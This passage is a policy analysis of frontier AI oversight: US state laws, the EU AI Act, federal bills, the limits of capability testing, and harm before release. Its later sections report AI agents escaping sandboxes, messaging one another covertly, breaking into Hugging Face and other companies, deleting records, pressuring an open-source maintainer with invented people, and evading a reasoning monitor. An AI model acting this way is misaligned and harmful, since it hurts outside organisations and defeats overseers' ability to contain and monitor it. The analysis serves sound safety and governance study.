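The state laws demand the least. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, explains that all three rely on transparency, written safety frameworks and incident reporting. Under California's SB 53, developers must publish a report on a frontier model before or when releasing it. Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue must include a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

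SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. These deadlines help officials learn about a problem, but California can't use SB 53 to order a model offline after a worrying report. It would have to ask a court to do that under some other law.

A fine of $1 million is small compared with the cost of a frontier model. The published risk assessment may matter more, because a company can be caught contradicting it. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the laws work best against a company that hides what it knows and do little about one that openly accepts a risk other people find too high.

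In the EU, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories must write a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model with systemic risk on the EU market. The report must describe the model, their tests and safeguards, and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

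The Commission's AI Office receives this report but does not approve it. The developer may submit it on the day of release, or up to 15 working days later if it supplies an interim report and the office believes it is acting in good faith. The office may therefore have no time to read the report before customers get the model. Its main power comes after release, when the AI Act allows the Commission to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

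The EU's system acts late even compared with other oversight of finished models. It suits a model that the developer runs on its own servers and can withdraw within a day, but it is much less suited to a model whose weights are openly published.

### Whether American developers need approval

No American law or published rule requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, though the government's actions can look like licensing to outsiders. The government took Fable 5 offline in June and decided who could regain access to Mythos 5 first. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026), the White House also told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6.

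President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It told agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

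The administration settled the details of the tests in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that a White House official did not immediately explain how the government would report results or which measures it would use. The framework was still secret more than a month later, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Such secrecy would be hard to maintain under a licensing rule, because developers would need to read the rule to comply with it.

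The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless describes the order as "voluntary in form" but more than an invitation, pointing to the classified benchmarks and the government-managed review period before release. The companies also know that the government has binding export controls, which Section 3(c) leaves untouched because it limits only that section of the order. The administration used those controls ten days after signing the order.

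Government approval before release is a matter of practice, and the government can legally punish a company that ignores it. At the end of June, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to any model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards. A company in its position could legally launch such a model over the government's objections unless the government issued an order against it, but doing so would be risky.

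Under a licensing law, a company would know who decides and on what grounds, and could normally challenge a refusal. When officials ask for early access without such a law, they can respond to a danger that no legislator thought of, but they can also favour one company over another or stop asking. This practice also does little about a developer that the government hasn't noticed.

The agreement that six companies made with the White House does not change this. Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'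 AI development*). Under its text, these steps could later become law.

The accord had no dates until early December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form a team that monitors model safety, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting. The pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors' findings, so a company could hire an auditor on 31 December and launch a new model the next day without breaking its promise.

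### Three bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress was considering several proposals to put approval into law but had passed none. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it establish evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

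Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a licence for finished models, because developers would need approval before each release. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect make the administration's current practice official. The FRONTIER Act, revised by Representative Lori Trahan, prescribes the least of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Under both bills, independent organisations would do the testing.

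The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. They would test each model before the company used it internally and again before release, and the model would have to meet government standards. The act would also allow limits on how fast companies develop new models. It is the only one of the three that clearly addresses the time between training and release, which most existing rules leave to the developer.

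Government evaluators who work inside a company see more than visiting auditors, and the company doesn't pay them. But they may come to share its outlook, as inspectors in other industries sometimes have. To hire people who can test frontier models, the government would also have to compete with companies that pay far more. Independent organisations could pay better, but their income would then depend on the industry they judge.

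The SAFE AI Act's worst weakness is its timing. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Anthropic released two more versions in the five months after Fable 5, the second being Fable 5.2. At that rate, it would release about seven more before most of the Act's measures applied.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

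Anthropic had been promoting a very different design in a confidential bill it was circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. The draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove this in federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

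Safety advocates objected strongly. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might make stopping a dangerous model harder than it already was. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

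The draft's rules for evaluators also drew criticism. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours, but they could certify themselves, and the company they checked could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could not raise the standard later, because the draft did not let it set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

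Anthropic's draft would also have replaced parts of the state laws, including rules on public disclosure and incident reporting. Hashim noted that the version of the FRONTIER Act then before Congress did much the same. Anthropic's draft went further and would have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

There is a respectable argument for involving a judge. In June, officials cut off Anthropic's two best models without going to court first, over a finding that the company says weaker models could reproduce. A court would have made the officials show their evidence. Critics also connected the June cutoff to the proposal to involve a judge. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. Hashim also credited the draft with good provisions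 on company security and on models that escape containment, which improved on the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic answered the criticism only in part, and addressed the complaint about state laws better than the one about imminence. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He also suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

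Imminence is the harder problem, because tests before release rarely provide evidence of it. A test can show that a model would help a novice make a dangerous virus, but not that a particular novice is about to try. One judge might accept that releasing such a model to millions of people makes harm imminent, but another might want to see an actual plot, and by the time one emerged the model would have been in use for some time.

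The SAFE AI Act uses a similar phrase for its emergency powers, which apply to models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). But the bill would also let the government refuse an ordinary release because a model seemed unacceptably dangerous, even without an emergency. In Anthropic's draft, an emergency was the only ground for stopping a model, so most of what testers learn before a release could not have been used to block that release.

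## How reliably dangerous capabilities can be measured

The power to block a release is only as useful as the test results that guide it. The argument for overseeing models after training assumes that testers can measure a finished model's danger before someone has to decide what to do with it. The evidence that they can is much stronger when a test finds a dangerous ability than when it finds none.

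### What success and failure show

Suppose testers want to know whether the hypothetical company's model can break into a corporate network. They build a practice network, give the model tools and instructions, and let it try. If it breaks in without cheating, they know it can break into networks of that kind. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or the instructions may have been poor, a tool may have been missing, or the testers may have stopped too soon.

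Capability elicitation means getting a model to show the best it can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about a test configuration unless it explains how the model's capabilities were elicited.

Test results also depend on luck. A model with a 30% chance of succeeding at each attempt will probably fail a single test, but has only about a 3% chance of failing ten in a row. A model with a 5% chance will more likely than not fail all ten, yet an attacker who could try a hundred times would almost certainly succeed at least once. Failure is therefore good evidence of inability only if the testers tried hard and made many attempts.

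### A government test of hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test of this kind on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that AISI built for testing. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

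Mythos Preview had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It took over the whole network in three of them, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for its true success rate. The test network was also easier to attack than most real ones, because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given initial access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

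Mythos Preview failed on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which is meant to test attacks on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so AISI learned little about its skill at attacking the industrial ones.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, the improvement on The Last Ones could be luck, but the first solutions to Cooling Tower are harder to attribute to chance. A decision based on the earlier checkpoint would have assumed a limit that the newer one no longer had.

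### A laboratory trial with novices

Biology is harder to test because a dangerous plan also has to work in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half, chosen at random, could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

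Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. So few people finished that the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

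Partial progress was more informative. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they hadn't planned, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. That suggests a modest benefit but doesn't establish one.

Results on written tests had been much more alarming. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study done entirely on computers, gave eight sets of biology tasks to ten novices without a science background and 47 with one. Novices who had AI were about four times as accurate as those who didn't. Success at answering questions evidently doesn't guarantee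 success at lab work such as keeping cells alive.

The laboratory trial could also understate the danger. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to ask what had gone wrong. A determined attacker might put in more effort. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate or applying it to AI connected to tools that automate laboratory work.

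A change of tools has already overturned a similar result in hacking. RAND, an American research organisation, had found that people using 2025 chatbots got no statistically significant benefit on a set of hacking challenges, and almost never solved the harder ones within eight hours. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets a model do the work itself. Using two models available in April 2026, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The models had improved, but they also no longer depended on a beginner to carry out their advice, a change that a test of people using chatbots couldn't have measured.

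### How much the set-up changes the score

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how much a model's score depends on the number of tokens testers let it use. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks, at an 80% success rate, rose from about 2 hours to 14, though the models themselves had not changed.

Longer tasks require more tokens, so a tight token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are the most important tests. For example, no model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. A company that stopped at 2 million could wrongly conclude that the model was below its capability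 threshold.

Larger token budgets raise scores much more on some tests than on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared up to 12 models on seven benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Going beyond the usual budget added about 12 percentage points on a mathematics test and on a test of expert knowledge, though the gain varied widely between models. It added less than half a point on a medical test and on one of the software tests. On the shorter hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so even that limit was too low to show the most they could do.

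An attacker can also improve the software around a model or lightly retrain it. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured what such changes could achieve with less than $36 of computing time. The small open model it tested initially solved 58% of 36 hacking tasks from a competition for high-school students. The best of the changes raised that score by more than 40%, to above 80%. The largest gains required repeated attempts, which a real target might not allow, and the tasks were easy by current standards. Even so, a developer that tests only the original set-up would miss an improvement that takes less than $36 of computing time.

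Newer and larger models benefit as well. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes better control software for models that carry out AI research tasks. The software raised the average score of GLM-5.2 from 30.3 to 37.2 and that of Claude Opus 4.8 from 35.7 to 42.3, without changing either model. The weaker model with the better software therefore outscored the stronger one with the standard software. The tasks did not test dangerous skills, but nothing suggests that the effect would be different for those skills.

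In response to this problem, an international network of government AI institutes included elicitation experiments in its July 2026 guidance for outside evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). The guidance helps only if evaluators have enough time and access to follow it.

### What testers run short of

Time is the most obvious shortage. In July 2026, some testers told the news site Axios that they were getting far less time to test models before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). The biology trial ran for eight weeks, during which four new frontier models came out, and it occupied four people for over a year.

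METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using quicker tests for models released in between. The company accepts some extra risk for a few months and can tighten its safeguards if a trial then finds a problem. This is reasonable for hosted models, but METR acknowledges that it doesn't work for irreversible releases.

The quicker tests also become obsolete. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index on tests that were meant to stay difficult for years but that models master within months. David Slater of Armadin, which uses AI agents to test clients' security, said its agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and by late 2025 the company considered them useless.

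AISI has the same problem with its own private tasks. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks estimated to take a person at least eight hours, on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps the limit that low partly because models given more tokens succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. A perfect score shows that a model has the skill, but not how much harder a task it could complete, so two models with perfect scores may differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

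People who can run good tests are scarce, and METR says this shortage, especially of people who can organise the work, is the main barrier to more trials like the one in biology. Outside testers of new models often share a single connection with a usage cap, so they can't run large tests in the time available. Companies grant this access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side". That could make it harder for testers to report that a model is dangerous.

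Cost limits some tests more than others. AISI paid an average of about $10 per attempt at its limit of 50 million tokens, so five attempts at each of the 71 hacking tasks that McFadyen and colleagues used would cost about $3,600. But costs rise quickly for harder tasks, because AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same amount to the success rate. Going from 50 to 100 million tokens raises the success rate about as much as going from 5 to 10 million, but uses ten times as many extra tokens.

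Realistic tests cost far more to build. Someone asked the testing company EquiStamp to build a hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive told Axios that, to do so responsibly, the company would have to buy information about the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. The biology trial cost $1.9 million. Networks with active human defenders are also much more complex and expensive to build than undefended ones, according to Sperisen and colleagues, and the result depends on the defenders' skill.

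A frontier developer could easily afford these sums. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the hypothetical company's pre-training run costs about $125 million, so the biology trial would add only 1.5%. Independent testing companies and universities have the least reason to want a favourable result, but they would find the same bill much harder to pay and often can't afford the best tests.

More money would not solve the problem of abilities and behaviour that nobody thought to test, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy. During the RAND study, one model saved time and money by using the progress another model had already made in breaking into a system. The challenges were meant to measure whether a model could solve them, and the researchers noticed this behaviour only because they were watching. The biology trial covered one danger, a beginner doing laboratory work, and did not measure how much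 AI would help a team of experts design something new.

Chan also told Axios that models are learning to recognise when someone is evaluating them, which means their behaviour in a test predicts their behaviour in use less reliably.

### Tests and compute counts on the same footing

A count of training compute can also mislead in both directions, though for different reasons:

| | Count of training compute | Test of the finished model |
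|---|---|---|
| Danger understated | An efficient developer gets a dangerous model from a small run | Testers use weak prompts or tools, stop too early, or never test the dangerous skill |
| How the mistake comes to light | Someone happens to test the small model, or misuses it | Someone gets more out of the model, often after release |
| Danger overstated | A large run produces a harmless model | The test is easier than real life, with no defenders or no laboratory work |
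| How the mistake comes to light | Ordinary tests, usually soon after training | A realistic trial, which can take a year or more |

Both are more worrying when they understate danger, because that mistake may stay hidden until someone exploits it.

AISI cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. A weakly elicited model can therefore look as if it was trained with a fraction of the compute it actually used. But differences in training method can matter just as much, as the 41-fold efficiency gap that Mertens and colleagues found shows.

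An imperfect direct test is likely to be more informative than a count of training operations, mainly because it uses the actual model. Its results therefore reflect the effects of the training method, which a count of operations misses. Neither measure captures what better tools will later add to the model's capabilities.

The argument is strongest when a test reveals a dangerous capability. Once Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated network three times, it was unreasonable to believe it lacked the skill, whatever its estimated training compute. The argument is much weaker when a test finds nothing, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose one in fifty models above a compute threshold is dangerous, and good testers flag 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. If they flag a model, the chance that it is dangerous rises from 2% to about 14%. If they don't, it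 falls to about 0.5%.

Now suppose the testers had only a few days and raise the alarm for just 30% of the dangerous models. An alarm still means something, since it roughly triples the chance of danger to 6%. But if they raise none, the chance that the model is dangerous is

(0.02 × 0.7) / (0.02 × 0.7 + 0.98 × 0.9) ≈ 1.6%

That is barely lower than the 2% the regulator could have assumed from the compute threshold alone. A regulator who treats the result as proof of safety would be worse off than one who never saw it.

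Direct tests are most convincing for skills like hacking, where a computer can check whether an attack worked and testers can run many attempts. They are least convincing for slow laboratory work, for skills whose tests have become too easy for current models, and for dangers nobody has imagined. Compute is more useful in the last case because a regulator can use it without knowing which skill to look for. If a model took ten times as much compute as anything tested before, that is a reason to be careful with it even when no existing test finds a danger.

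## Harm before release: internal use and testing accidents

People who favor acting late assume that nothing serious will go wrong while a finished model is being tested on its developer's computers, but those who favor acting early assume that a dangerous model can do harm even while its developer holds the only copy. Harm of this kind before release was mostly a prediction at the start of 2025. In 2026 several models broke into real companies' systems during tests, so there is now some evidence to check the prediction against.

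### Why a model is not like a car

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, starts with ordinary products. Before selling their products, carmakers run crash tests and toymakers check for choking hazards, because the main danger is to the customer. A car endangers almost nobody until someone buys it, so testing before release suits products like these. AI companies' safety policies had mostly adopted the same approach.

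METR argues that a powerful model can cause harm before it is released. Someone could steal the weights, or an employee could secretly misuse the model. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) could also pursue goals that nobody gave it, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to an outside computer. A test a week before launch is too late if any of this has already happened. Society requires people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology to have strong security long before anyone uses their results, and METR wants the same for AI.

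METR points out that if a company stops using a model internally, the risks of internal use stop too, but the weights can still be stolen. A model that nobody runs can do harm only through theft, because misuse by staff and misbehaviour by agents both require someone to run it. The developer therefore has some choice about when those two risks begin, but it can't test the model without running it.

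METR called testing before release necessary but not sufficient. It also asked companies to forecast what their next models could do, to test for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use, and to secure the weights of existing models before developing stronger ones. It wanted more openness about unreleased models, though it admitted that secrecy gives some protection against thieves.

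Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, went further in July 2026. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post quoted by Axios, adding that a smart model with the wrong goals would already do harm during training or internal tests. The claim is too strong for misuse, because a criminal who wants a model's help usually needs access to it, which release provides. It is more convincing for harm a model does without being asked, and Hobbhahn was writing just after an example of such harm.

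### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The trouble at OpenAI began during training. In May and June 2026, the company was using reinforcement learning on several research models. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the most important one Internal Model 1. Many of its agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access, in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). On 12 May one of them left a message for other agents on an internal service, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. But the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests after repairing the service.

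During those tests, the agents got around their isolation again, shared their discoveries and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for a way to pass the test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, 68 days after the first message and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

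The tests ran with few safeguards. OpenAI had left out the protections included in its customers' versions because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Its monitors, which read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, already covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

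A check before release, however strict, could not have prevented the break-in, because the company never meant to release Internal Model 1. OpenAI (2026) described it in a July update as a research prototype for internal use only.

### Accidents in tests of Claude and Gemini

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) found that Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. In August the company found a seventh run, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. All seven took place in hacking exercises built by an outside partner, the security firm Irregular. Claude was told in the instructions that it had no internet access, but the exercises were set up wrongly and gave it access.

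The models still had their safety training, but they ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public versions. Claude Opus 4.7 did the most damage. It took login details, reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data and, according to Anthropic's later account, deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code that 15 real systems ran, and then got into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

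These exercises, which caused the harm, were part of the checks that Anthropic regularly runs before release. Anthropic's other pre-release audits hadn't shown that its models might behave this badly, because none had tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate probably reflects how rarely the exercises were connected to the internet by mistake more than how the models behave when they are connected. In Anthropic's simulation of this situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

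Google's case looks similar. In May 2026, Gemini models that Irregular was testing reached the open web and entered three companies' servers (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). The test was apparently misconfigured, and Gemini reportedly took no information. Google confirmed the incident only in September, after a newspaper report. Here too, the harm occurred during a test before release, so that test could hardly have prevented it. Meta also confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test (CNN, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*).

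### The British government's test

AISI had a different kind of accident in late July. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions that went beyond the limits of the test, across ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

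In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert, but that alert came from general network monitoring, three days after the activity started.

This case is weaker evidence about harm before release, because Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5 in June. If a check before that launch had revealed the behaviour, AISI could have restricted the model's internet access. AISI admits that it had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

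### Months of use inside the company

The accidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and AISI all happened in training or tests. Ordinary internal use could matter more, because it lasts longer and gives a model more access. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that an internal research system might be able to read a company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs. Employees may also use versions that comply with any request.

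Suppose 1,000 employees of the hypothetical company each run 50 sessions a day for 60 days before the public gets access, for a total of three million sessions. If one session in 100,000 leads to serious trouble, as in the earlier example of a limited release, the company can expect 30 cases before launch.

How long models are used internally before release is mostly unknown. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before allowing wide internal use, and that staff then used it widely during the later stages of its development. On average, staff thought the model made them four times as productive, so a company has a strong reason not to delay internal use. But neither the 24 hours nor the "later stages" gives the time from first internal use to release.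 Some prototypes, such as Internal Model 1, are used internally and never released.

Companies may keep more of their models internal in future. Axios reported in November 2026 that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were far more capable than the public ones and hard to contain even in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep such models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited access, or stop training stronger models.

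The report relies on unnamed sources, so outsiders can't check how dangerous the models are. Still, the first of these options is odd, because a company that found a model too dangerous to release would keep using it where outsiders see least and the fewest rules apply. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

### What the law misses

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* compares the rules as they stood in January 2026: the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It finds gaps in which models the rules cover, when assessments happen and what regulators can find out.

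California and New York count a model as deployed only when a third party gets access to it. They separately require large developers to assess the risks of internal use, and to review that assessment before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". The federal bill would forbid companies that don't comply from releasing models, which would have no effect on a model that stays inside the company. The EU's rules probably cover most working internal systems, though they exempt systems built and used solely for scientific research. A company might be tempted to claim that exemption for a prototype, but the paper argues that research to improve a commercial product shouldn't qualify.

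Timing is a problem because internal models keep changing. A company might assess a model in January and fine-tune it every day in February. By March the model could be much more capable, but the company decides whether any of the changes was big enough to report. California and New York require a summary of internal risks every three months. At OpenAI, 70 days passed between the first unauthorised message and the public disclosure, so both could have fallen between two summaries. Incident reports have shorter deadlines, but someone has to recognise the incident first, and Anthropic took seven months to find its January incident.

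Regulators also have trouble finding out which models exist. Some rules let them demand detailed information, but they need to know which company and model to ask about. New York makes large developers register, which identifies the companies but not the models they use internally. The quarterly summaries don't include the test data behind them, and in the EU a company must provide the detailed report on a model only when it puts that model on the market. American nuclear plants, by contrast, have government inspectors on site.

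A case from September shows how much depends on what a company chooses to disclose. OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said the industry has no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour in training, testing and use, and promised to propose one.

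Charnock and colleagues had suggested in April what companies should disclose about internal models, under the headings of capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Four questions have priority:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
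- What share of the changes to the company's training systems does a human expert review, and how?

Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changed significantly. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted outsiders would see the sensitive details. This seems a modest request because companies already publish some of this information for models they release. The main weakness is that outsiders would struggle to verify the answers. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because the reports leave a written record that others can check later.

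The proposal might still have missed the accidents of 2026. It covers models that do privileged work for the company, such as writing research code or producing training data. A prototype that is still in training, or taking a hacking test, may not be doing any such work. The question about monitoring could have exposed the gap at OpenAI, but only if the company had understood it to include models being tested. The proposal also doesn't ask how long each internal deployment had been running, which is the most relevant number here. Charnock and colleagues considered that question but gave it a lower priority.

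### Better containment or no training

Many people who accept this evidence would still object that it doesn't justify preventing a training run. The known damage is some stolen data and login details, deleted records and a lot of repair work. Nobody is known to have died, and better security would have stopped most of it. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, says the Hugging Face break-in is more a story about containment than about an attacker, and argues that long-established security practices still decide the outcome.

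The companies' findings largely support this. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. Its standard classifiers for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. OpenAI found that adding the ChatGPT version's instructions and control software can make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same hacking test.

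A ban would also have been imprecise, because a compute limit low enough to prevent Internal Model 1 would probably have prevented GPT-5.6 Sol too, which was comparable in scale.

But most of these accidents say little about how well good containment works, because the models didn't have to break it:

| Case | Internet access | Did the models break through a barrier? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, apart from a service for installing software | Yes |
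| Anthropic's four incidents | Open by mistake | No |
| Google | Apparently open by mistake | Apparently not |
| AISI | Open on purpose | No |

Only OpenAI's barrier, a sandbox the company had tested, was working as designed. It failed because the agents found flaws that nobody knew about. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that tighter sandboxes and monitoring help but don't solve the basic problem of building a box that can hold something much smarter than its builders.

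Monitors can fail too. Anthropic tested a new kind that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the whole setting as simulated. A different monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. Luck also limited some of the damage. When Anthropic restarted its internal research model from various points in the incident, the model usually continued the attack it had abandoned the first time. AISI says that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on alert people.

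Early oversight can also require containment without banning a training run. OpenAI's agents began misbehaving during training, so containment that is ready only when training ends comes too late. A rule could require secure sandboxes and working monitors before a run starts. OpenAI did something like this voluntarily. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

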